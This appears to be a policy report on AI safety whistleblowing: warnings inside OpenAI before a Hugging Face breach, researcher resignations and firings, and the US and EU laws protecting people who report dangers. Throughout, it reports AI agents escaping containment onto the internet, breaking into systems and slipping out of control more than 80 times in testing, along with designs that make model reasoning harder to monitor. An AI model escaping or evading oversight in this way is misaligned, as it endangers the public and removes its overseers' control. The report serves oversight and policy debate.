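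Reporters saw the messages, so there is little doubt that the employees sent a warning. It is harder to judge how precise the warning was, because the article paraphrases the emails and doesn't name the executives who replied. An executive acting in good faith could more easily dismiss a general complaint about monitoring than a warning that agents might escape onto the internet. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security, and that Altman was not closely involved, but that doesn't establish who read the emails. *The New York Times* is also suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, as its article disclosed.

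Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" and said OpenAI had slowed some development. In his reported answer, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with the two employees.

Outsiders met some of the same resistance. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that Hacktron's researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. Hacktron may have had more success than the employees because it could demonstrate a flaw, while they were warning about a failure that had not happened yet.

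In late October OpenAI published a result that supports the employees' argument. Constantin reports that when the company replayed the Hugging Face incident, its new monitoring tools flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong, so detection was easier than it would have been in July. Still, the replay suggests closer monitoring could have given staff time to stop the break-in.

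The emails could help answer Hawley's question to OpenAI about what its leaders understood when they approved the July tests. The House Democrats who received OpenAI's 31 August reply later pointed out that it had not mentioned the warnings. The newspaper published its report the day before Hawley's hearing, where nobody from OpenAI testified. The public thus learned of the warnings more than two months after the breach, although executives had heard them in time to act.

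### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage when a model absorbs vast amounts of data, and had worked at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic earlier in 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote on X under his own name.

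The rest of his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, explained why. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in the risks to civilisation. He said people at Anthropic understood the risks but were racing to get there first because they didn't trust anyone else to act responsibly. He thought a private company should not be making such a gamble. He also claimed that executives who sound measured in the press admit their fears in private.

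Coxon offered a judgement of risk and did not reveal a hidden incident or a broken rule. The closest his thread came to inside information was his account of what his colleagues believed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a senior colleague, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, which means making sure that such a system does what people intend. His reply is stronger evidence than Coxon's resignation because he works on this problem and still had a job he could lose.

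Anthropic did not immediately comment on Coxon's departure, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. He told the newspaper that he had found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His complaint is hard for one company to resolve, because he would still object to the race even if Amodei improved Anthropic's safety work.

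Some critics doubted the story behind the resignation. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, said the story had become "a lot more complicated", and the site filed the article under "AI fearmongering", among other labels. A stronger objection is that nobody can check a forecast of extinction, and skill at training models doesn't make someone good at predicting their effects on civilisation. People who fear AI may also be more likely to join a company known for its safety work, so agreement among its staff is weaker evidence than it seems. These objections weaken Coxon's forecast more than his report that colleagues share his fears.

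Legislators took up the warning quickly, but it may have influenced them less than was reported. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that the post drew more than 100 million views and brought Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together on a safety-testing bill. The article appeared four days after the resignation and quotes neither the senators nor the bill. If three Senate offices had agreed on legislation by then, they had probably started work on it before Coxon quit.

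In October, Coxon told the New York City Council that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes". The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* reports that he thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. He was a credible witness to the mood inside two companies, but he gave councillors few facts that they could ask those companies to confirm or explain.

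Amodei and Altman both endorsed slower development after Coxon resigned, but Amodei had already moved in that direction. In July, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which said that society might need the option of gaining time to deal with the risks. Coxon may have made the matter more urgent for Amodei, but he didn't change Amodei's mind about the principle.

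### What led to the three dismissals

Korbak, Balesni and Wang were still working at OpenAI when they came into conflict with it. News that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers broke on 1 October. The fullest account came later that month in a *Wall Street Journal* report, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

The dispute was about the "chain of thought", the running notes a model writes while it works through a problem. People can read these notes to find out what the model is doing, as investigators did after the Hugging Face breach. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that companies should preserve people's ability to read these notes. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI and three of its competitors. By the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing designs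 that would let models reason for longer while writing down less.

Ryan Greenblatt, then the chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid that change. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and then wrote a similar proposal with several colleagues. Balesni says he discussed the second proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

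Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR on its investigation of the breach, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs. Korbak says they communicated through OpenAI's chat system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak and asked for the researchers' Signal messages with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages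 to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

### What OpenAI alleges and what the researchers deny

OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for violating "clear policies on handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. In a 9 October note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described, but did not say what it was.

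The researchers describe different reasons for each firing. Korbak says OpenAI told him he had dealt with a third party through unsanctioned channels. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he responded that "talking to METR" was his job. He and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders cited their use of disappearing messages. OpenAI confirmed it had not approved Signal for this work, but said using it was not the only reason.

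Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, but it hadn't. In September, by her account, she opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and didn't share its contents. OpenAI's spokeswoman then said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves its objection to Wang's conduct unexplained. What Wang says she was accused of differs from the popular version of the case, in which three researchers leaked to a safety organisation.

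All three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. They also deny being the source for The Information, and Greenblatt says he never gives confidential information to reporters. On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, saying that they had acted within the company's working norms and had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, ensure that people can still monitor its models, and let its researchers talk openly with outside safety experts. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed".

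OpenAI's agreement with the recommendations makes the dismissals harder to explain as a policy dispute, but endorsing them in general terms committed the company to little. The public still doesn't know what information OpenAI believes the researchers mishandled or who received it. Disappearing messages make it harder to find out, because they can erase evidence of innocence as well as guilt. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI could reasonably answer that an employee who discusses sensitive work with an outsider should keep a record.

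Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The timing gives his claim some support, since they had spent their final months pressing the company on safety. But they had also criticised it publicly for some time without losing their jobs. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. thezvi, a commentator sympathetic to the researchers, accepts that OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't easily disclose. He also recalls that an earlier employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, said OpenAI had dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board.

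Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked if they had caused less trouble. To test this, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal for work or opened email not meant for them.

### The House letter and the legal aftermath

In a letter of 29 October, Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats asked for some of that evidence. They wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, some about the Hugging Face breach, and set a deadline of 13 November. They also asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

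It is unclear whether OpenAI answered by the deadline. Such a promise would depend on how OpenAI defined a whistleblower. The company says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, so Altman could make the promise without conceding anything about Korbak, Balesni and Wang. An answer to the question about other dismissals would be more revealing, because OpenAI's personnel records could confirm it.

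None of the three is publicly known to have sued OpenAI, filed a complaint against it or reached a settlement, though a confidential settlement might leave no trace. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control, and attributes the breach to a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. The two employees' emails would be useful evidence for that claim if the state obtained them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

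### Do the dismissals discourage others?

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. Wang warned staff who do either that "you could be next, without being told why". Korbak and Wang both have an interest in making these claims, and the colleagues have not spoken publicly. OpenAI's research leaders say critical debates about safety happen at the company every day.

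Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that another researcher, David Robinson, resigned from OpenAI at around the same time and criticised its attitude to risk. Someone who is resigning no longer has to worry about dismissal, so the people most likely to keep quiet are those who want to stay.

The claim is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons, because employees don't know what those reasons were. Suppose Korbak had sent METR a secret design document over Signal. If OpenAI said so, his colleagues would know they could still discuss safety tests with METR through approved channels. Without an explanation, the safest choice is not to talk to METR. The phone inspections may have a wider effect, since an employee who has seen them might also hesitate to message a reporter or a Senate aide. The researchers' letter asked OpenAI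 to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would remove some of the uncertainty and require little of the company.

A later petition could also provide a rough check for a chilling effect. Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of employees at the leading companies. If far fewer people from OpenAI signed a similar petition, without a similar drop at its competitors, that would support Korbak's account better than anonymous reports of fear do.

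### OpenAI's case for secrecy

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to protect its model designs, which are among its most valuable secrets. A competitor that learned of a better design could copy it without paying for the research. Anthropic guards the same kind of information, so OpenAI's caution is not unusual.

Secrecy can also serve safety. In response to The Information's report, Pachocki said he worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. A detailed leak about such a design could speed up that race, even if the leaker wanted to stop it.

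But outsiders can learn about a danger without learning how to build the system that causes it. In early September, Pachocki himself acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which disclosed a loss of oversight without revealing the design. Balesni says he made the same distinction when he removed company secrets from the proposal he sent to Greenblatt. If he removed them properly, OpenAI's case for protecting its designs would not justify punishing him for sharing it.

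### Can outside evaluators replace leaks?

A company can reduce the need for leaks by giving independent evaluators inside access. Staff can then discuss problems with the evaluators without breaking their contracts, and the evaluators can check what they say against the company's records. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach showed how much such access can reveal. Coxon called it a "holy s—" moment and resigned days later.

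In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give METR staff "employee-like access", including office space, hardware and internal tools. It told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures. OpenAI said it had run a pilot that embedded researchers from METR and Redwood Research to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

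Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger on the evidence so far, because Anthropic tells employees in advance that they should talk to METR, which addresses the uncertainty OpenAI's staff now face. The comparison may change, since OpenAI's pilot involved two organisations instead of one and the company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. According to the *Journal*, OpenAI was also willing to work with METR after METR hired Greenblatt, which suggests that OpenAI's suspicion of him did not extend to the organisation.

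Both arrangements leave important decisions to the company. Anthropic can keep METR away from the architectural changes that worried Korbak and Balesni, and OpenAI can remove findings before the public sees them. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission also has a reason to avoid offending it. A law requiring access and publication would reduce that dependence, though it would still have to protect some designs.

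Evaluators may also examine the wrong evidence. The Hugging Face investigators could examine less than three weeks of activity, but the two employees had written to executives months before the breach. METR could learn from the logs what the agents did, but it took the employees and a newspaper to reveal that executives had been warned and had decided to proceed.

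## Which disclosures does the law protect?

The two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring reported a danger but, as far as outsiders know, no crime. That matters because a private employer in the United States can generally dismiss someone for any reason that no law or contract forbids. Whistleblower laws make exceptions, but most protect only people who report that someone has broken the law.

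A law that protects only reports of illegal conduct covers most safety concerns in an industry with detailed safety rules. An airline mechanic who sees a colleague skip an inspection can name the regulation that requires it, but a researcher who thinks her company is testing a dangerous AI model carelessly may find that no regulation covers the test. California now protects some reports of legal but dangerous AI development, and a bill in Congress would protect many more.

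### Laws about fraud and lawbreaking

Three older laws protect employees of AI companies who suspect a violation.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 18 U.S.C. 1514A | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | Fraud or a breach of SEC rules | A federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor | Reinstatement, back pay with interest, legal costs |
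| Dodd-Frank Act, 15 U.S.C. 78u-6 | Anyone who reports to the SEC, including staff of private companies | A violation of securities law | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal costs; sometimes a reward |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in California | A violation of any federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule | A government agency, a supervisor, a colleague with power to investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry | Damages, attorney's fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |

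Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank can both protect an employee who turns out to be wrong, as long as her suspicion was reasonable. Sarbanes-Oxley covers staff at Meta and Google, but it will cover those at OpenAI and Anthropic only once the companies register shares for their planned stock-market listings. Dodd-Frank applies to private companies too, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the law's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells only her manager about a fraud and is fired the next day has no claim under Dodd-Frank.

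The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Employees can't sue under the rule, so enforcement depends on the SEC's willingness to act, as it did when OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the agency in 2024.

Securities law can still apply to a safety problem if a company misleads investors about it. Suppose a company tells investors that it closely monitors its agents during tests, and a researcher knows that it doesn't. The poor monitoring may be legal, but the statement could be fraud if a reasonable investor would care about it. She could then report it to the SEC, and Dodd-Frank would protect her. If the company had told investors nothing about monitoring, she would probably not have that protection.

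Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), an employee is immune from liability under trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't cannot collect extra damages or attorney's fees from the employee in a federal trade-secret case. But the immunity doesn't stop the company from firing her, and it too requires a suspected violation.

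### California protects some reports of legal dangers

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It protects employees who disclose a developer's activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if those activities are legal. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

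The law also restricts who can use this protection. A "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes most safety researchers, but not an engineer who trains models, such as Jacob Coxon, or a recruiter who overhears something alarming. The definition doesn't mention contractors or former employees. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) also criticises these provisions, but credits the law with protecting internal reports and making companies inform staff of their rights.

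A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a "federal authority", a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. Companies may not punish her for this or use a contract to prevent it. If she sues, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and it must consider whether the punishment would discourage other employees from speaking up. If she wins, the court can award her attorney's fees. She can also seek remedies under other laws.

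The largest developers must also send monthly updates to an employee who uses their anonymous internal channel, telling her what they are doing about her report. They must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. This could stop a chief executive from keeping a warning from the board. If the two OpenAI employees had sent their warning through such a channel in the spring, the directors should have seen it by about the time of the July tests.

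SB 53 also expands what employees can report under the older law, section 1102.5. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a company that breaks a promise in its framework breaks state law. Any employee in California can report that violation, whatever their job and however small the danger. But companies write their own frameworks, and a vague one gives employees much less to report.

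### New York's AI law loses its whistleblower section

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 would have protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. In March 2026 she signed an amended version that removed the whistleblower section, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a guide by the law firm Cooley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists the ten sections of the version that takes effect on 1 January 2027, and none concerns whistleblowers.

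The removal hurts employees less than it seems to, because New York has a strong general law. Since 2022, section 740 of the state's Labor Law has protected reports of conduct that an employee reasonably believes either breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", with no requirement that the danger be to 50 people. It also covers former employees and many independent contractors. They can report to a supervisor or to a public body, such as a member of Congress or a prosecutor. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public body, but not in an emergency or when they reasonably expect physical harm or the destruction of evidence. A court can order reinstatement and lost pay, and can add punitive damages if the employer acted wilfully or maliciously.

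In September 2026 Letitia James, New York's attorney general, invited people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to report it through a confidential portal. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists the laws she could enforce, including a state data-security law and the federal law against hacking. She can sue a company only if it has broken a law, so someone who reports unsafe but legal conduct might be protected without the report leading to any action.

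### The European Union protects some public disclosures

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers more people than the American laws, including current and former staff, job applicants, shareholders and volunteers. Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the act since 2 August 2026. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without openly violating them. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so badly monitored tests could be a breach in Europe even where no American rule forbids them.

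Staff can report inside the company or directly to an authority. In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel that accepts anonymous reports. An employee can also go public, for example by telling a journalist, if she has reported to an authority and it has not acted within three months, or six in complex cases. She doesn't have to wait if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent or manifest danger, or that an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach properly.

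If her employer punishes her, it has to prove that it had a good reason other than her disclosure. She is entitled to full compensation for retaliation, and the directive protects her from liability for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. But these rights apply through the national laws of member states, so a researcher in Paris or Dublin can rely on them. A researcher in San Francisco can use the AI Office's channel, but she would struggle to enforce European protections against an employer that dismissed her in California.

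### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover much of what existing American law leaves out. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Republican Representative Jay Obernolte leads the House version, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025).

The bill would protect reports of two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire advanced AI technology. William Saunders told the Senate about this kind of lapse at OpenAI in 2024. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second part of that definition would cover legal conduct. Luskin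 notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that a whistleblower would not have to prove that anyone broke the law.

The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or someone at the company with power to address the problem. It forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment" as well as employment. That might stop a company from excluding a former employee from share sales because she had talked to Congress. OpenAI once threatened this kind of exclusion against a man who refused to sign its exit papers.

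Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department. If it had not decided within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. A successful claim would bring reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. The bill allows up to six years to sue, but it borrows its complaint procedure from an aviation safety law that ordinarily gives employees only 90 days to complain, so an employee who waited longer could miss the deadline for that first step.

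The bill's wording may have another weakness. It protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, and the trade-secret immunity covers only disclosures about a suspected violation of law. The bill calls a poor response to a danger an "AI violation" but doesn't make it illegal. If a researcher gave a senator a secret document about a danger that broke no law, the company could argue that she had no immunity, that her disclosure was therefore unlawful, and that the bill didn't protect her. A judge might well reject that argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to everything the bill covers.

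The Senate health committee has jurisdiction over the bill, and in 2025 twenty-two groups urged its chair, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to the Office of Senator Grassley. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Neither chamber appears to have passed it by early December, and it will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it.

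The bill's prospects in the new Congress look reasonable. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If they all supported a new version, they would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. Two Republicans, Grassley and Josh Hawley, already sponsor the current version. Trump would still have to sign the bill.

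Congress could also narrow the gap by making more dangerous conduct illegal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. If one of them became law, an employee in California who saw her company evade an evaluation could report a violation under section 1102.5. She would still need a law like Grassley's to protect her when she reported dangers that the regulator had not foreseen.

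### A danger without a broken rule

Suppose a safety researcher works for a privately held frontier AI company. She believes the company monitors tests of a new model so poorly that the agents could escape and shut down a hospital network. No rule requires better monitoring, and the company hasn't promised it to investors or in its safety framework. She tells someone, and the company fires her for it.

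Sarbanes-Oxley, Dodd-Frank and section 1102.5 don't protect her, because she doesn't suspect a violation. The table shows whether another law would, depending on where she works and whom she told.

| Whom she tells | California (SB 53) | New York (section 740) | Federal bill, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes, if she can show a catastrophic risk | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
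| A state attorney general | Yes, if she tells California's and can show a catastrophic risk | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | Probably, as a law enforcement agency |
| A senator | Unclear | Yes, usually after telling a supervisor | Yes |
| An outside evaluator | No | No | No |
| A journalist | No | No | No |

California's SB 53 may not protect a researcher who reports to a senator, because the law doesn't define "federal authority" and a court could decide that the term means an agency. She could instead go to the state attorney general, who may pass her report to the federal government. That would be safer for her but slower, and she would lose control over whether Congress saw the report.

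An outside evaluator such as METR may understand her concern better than anyone else on the list, but no law in the table protects her for talking to one. She would need the company's permission, and the October dismissals at OpenAI show that an employee and a company can disagree about what the company permitted. The federal bill might cover disclosures to an evaluator who was "working for the employer" and had the power to investigate, but an independent evaluator would have good reason to reject that description.

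The most awkward omission is disclosure to journalists, since press reports led OpenAI to withdraw its exit terms and Meta to delete its rules allowing romantic chats with children. In the EU, the directive would protect the researcher if she went to the press and met its conditions. In the United States, she would go to the press at her own risk, unless she could persuade a regulator or legislator to act first.

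Small changes in the facts can change which disclosures the law protects. If the company's framework had promised continuous monitoring, she could report the broken promise to any government agency under section 1102.5, and the trade-secret immunity would apply. A researcher worried about a test should read her company's published framework, and preferably see a lawyer, before she decides what to report and to whom.

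### Secrets, security and mistaken reports

A company can reasonably fear that a wider right to report will expose its trade secrets. The American laws reduce this risk by protecting disclosures to officials and managers but not to the public. California exempts employees' reports under SB 53 from its public-records law, and officials must "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing the reports on. The federal bill has no similar safeguard. If a senator received a secret design and read it aloud in the Senate, the Constitution would protect the senator from a lawsuit. Since 2002, Sarbanes-Oxley has allowed employees of listed companies to report fraud to members of Congress, so the risk is not new, but AI designs are unusually valuable and easy to copy.

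Reports can also create security risks. A description of how someone could steal a model would help a thief, and the bill protects such reports without specifying how a congressional office should store them. Requiring secure channels would address this better than excluding such reports from protection, because staff most need to report outside the company when it has ignored a serious weakness.

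Employees can also be wrong, or report a danger to protect themselves from a dismissal they see coming. The laws require a reasonable belief but not pure motives, since a resentful employee may still be right. SB 53 allows a company to discipline someone for conduct unrelated to her report even while a court order protects her. The EU directive requires penalties for knowingly false reports. Under the procedure that the federal bill borrows, the Labor Department can order an employee to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees for a frivolous or bad-faith complaint, which is too little to deter a well-paid researcher.

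The burden of proof is the more serious problem for companies. Once an employee has shown that her report contributed to her dismissal, a manager with good but poorly documented reasons may lose the case. But requiring the employee to prove retaliation is hard on her, because the company usually holds the evidence about its own motives. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give the example of a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch argue that almost nobody could prove that such a dismissal was retaliation.

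SB 53's burden of proof would suit a dispute like hers, but its definition of catastrophic risk probably would not cover a chatbot's harm to children, which can be severe without injuring more than 50 people in a single incident. The federal bill's phrase "substantial and specific danger" could cover that harm.

### Paying whistleblowers

Legal protection can restore a whistleblower's job, but it may not make up for a damaged career or lost equity, and only some laws also offer a reward. Under Dodd-Frank, a whistleblower whose original information leads to SEC penalties of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. The largest award the SEC has announced so far, in 2023, was nearly $279 million. The False Claims Act offers whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers from contractors that defraud it. An employee could use it if, for example, her company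 lied to the Pentagon about a model's safety tests to win a contract. Neither SB 53 nor the federal AI bill offers a reward.

One bill that the New York City Council examined at its October 2026 hearing would let any member of the public report a violation of the city's AI rules and receive 25% of what the city recovered, according to Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. Another would set penalties of up to $25,000 per instance for deploying certain AI models without outside validation and a means for a person to shut them down. A third would extend the city's whistleblower protections to employees and some contractors who report AI-related conduct that they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific threat to public health or safety. None had become law at the time of the hearing.

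The reward looks small beside what an insider could lose. A quarter of the maximum $25,000 penalty is $6,250. To receive the $1.7 million that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk, a whistleblower would have to help the city collect $6.8 million, which is the maximum penalty for 272 instances. The city might collect that much if it counts each deployment separately, but a whistleblower couldn't rely on it doing so. The bill might do more to encourage customers and competitors, who have less to lose by complaining.

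Larger rewards might lead an employee to wait for a violation to grow before reporting it, or to go to a regulator before giving her company a chance to fix the problem. Rewards also depend on a penalty for a violation, so they would not help a researcher who sees a danger that breaks no rule.

### Has anyone used the new protections?

No employee is publicly known to have sued an AI company under SB 53's whistleblower provisions in the law's first eleven months. Employees may have used the provisions without the public knowing, since reports to the attorney general are exempt from public-records requests and a company's internal channel is private.

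California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes the state's claims as unfair competition and public nuisance, not retaliation against a particular whistleblower. It is unclear whether any of the current and former employees quoted in the complaint reported to the state under SB 53.

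Better evidence should come from California's attorney general, who must publish an annual report from 1 January 2027 with anonymised, combined information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The annual report will probably show whether covered employees are using the official route, but it can't include people who stayed silent or whose jobs the law doesn't cover.

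## What can regulators obtain that a Senate committee cannot?

A state attorney general who receives a warning from an employee can subpoena the company and then sue it. In August 2026, House Democrats asked OpenAI how often its models had reached the internet without permission, and the company replied without giving a number. By November, OpenAI had given a broader count to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, telling his office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Bonta had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, but the company had also begun to disclose incidents on its own, so the subpoena may not be the only reason he got the figure.

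Regulators also have more time and staff. A senator has a few minutes to question an executive, while an agency's lawyers and technical experts can work on one company for years.

| | Senate committee | FTC | California's attorney general | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces a demand | The full Senate, then a court or prosecutor | A federal court, at the FTC's request | A state court, at the office's request | The Commission, by fining the company |
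| Access after the first answers | New letters, hearings or subpoenas | Further demands; regular reports under an order | Further subpoenas; regular meetings if the company agrees to them | Further requests and tests of the model |
| What the public usually sees | Letters and hearings | Little until a case or report | Little until a lawsuit or settlement | Little until a decision |
| Power to change conduct | None without a new law | A settlement or order | A settlement or court order | Required safety measures, or removal from the EU market |

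A committee's one advantage is that it can ask about anything Congress might legislate on. A regulator's questions must relate to a law it already enforces, and few American laws cover the testing of AI models.

### How the FTC compels answers

The FTC can send a company a civil investigative demand requiring documents, written answers and sworn testimony. Its commissioners must first adopt a resolution authorising compulsory demands in investigations of a particular subject. One of them can then sign a demand to a specific company, which must describe the conduct under investigation and the law that may apply.

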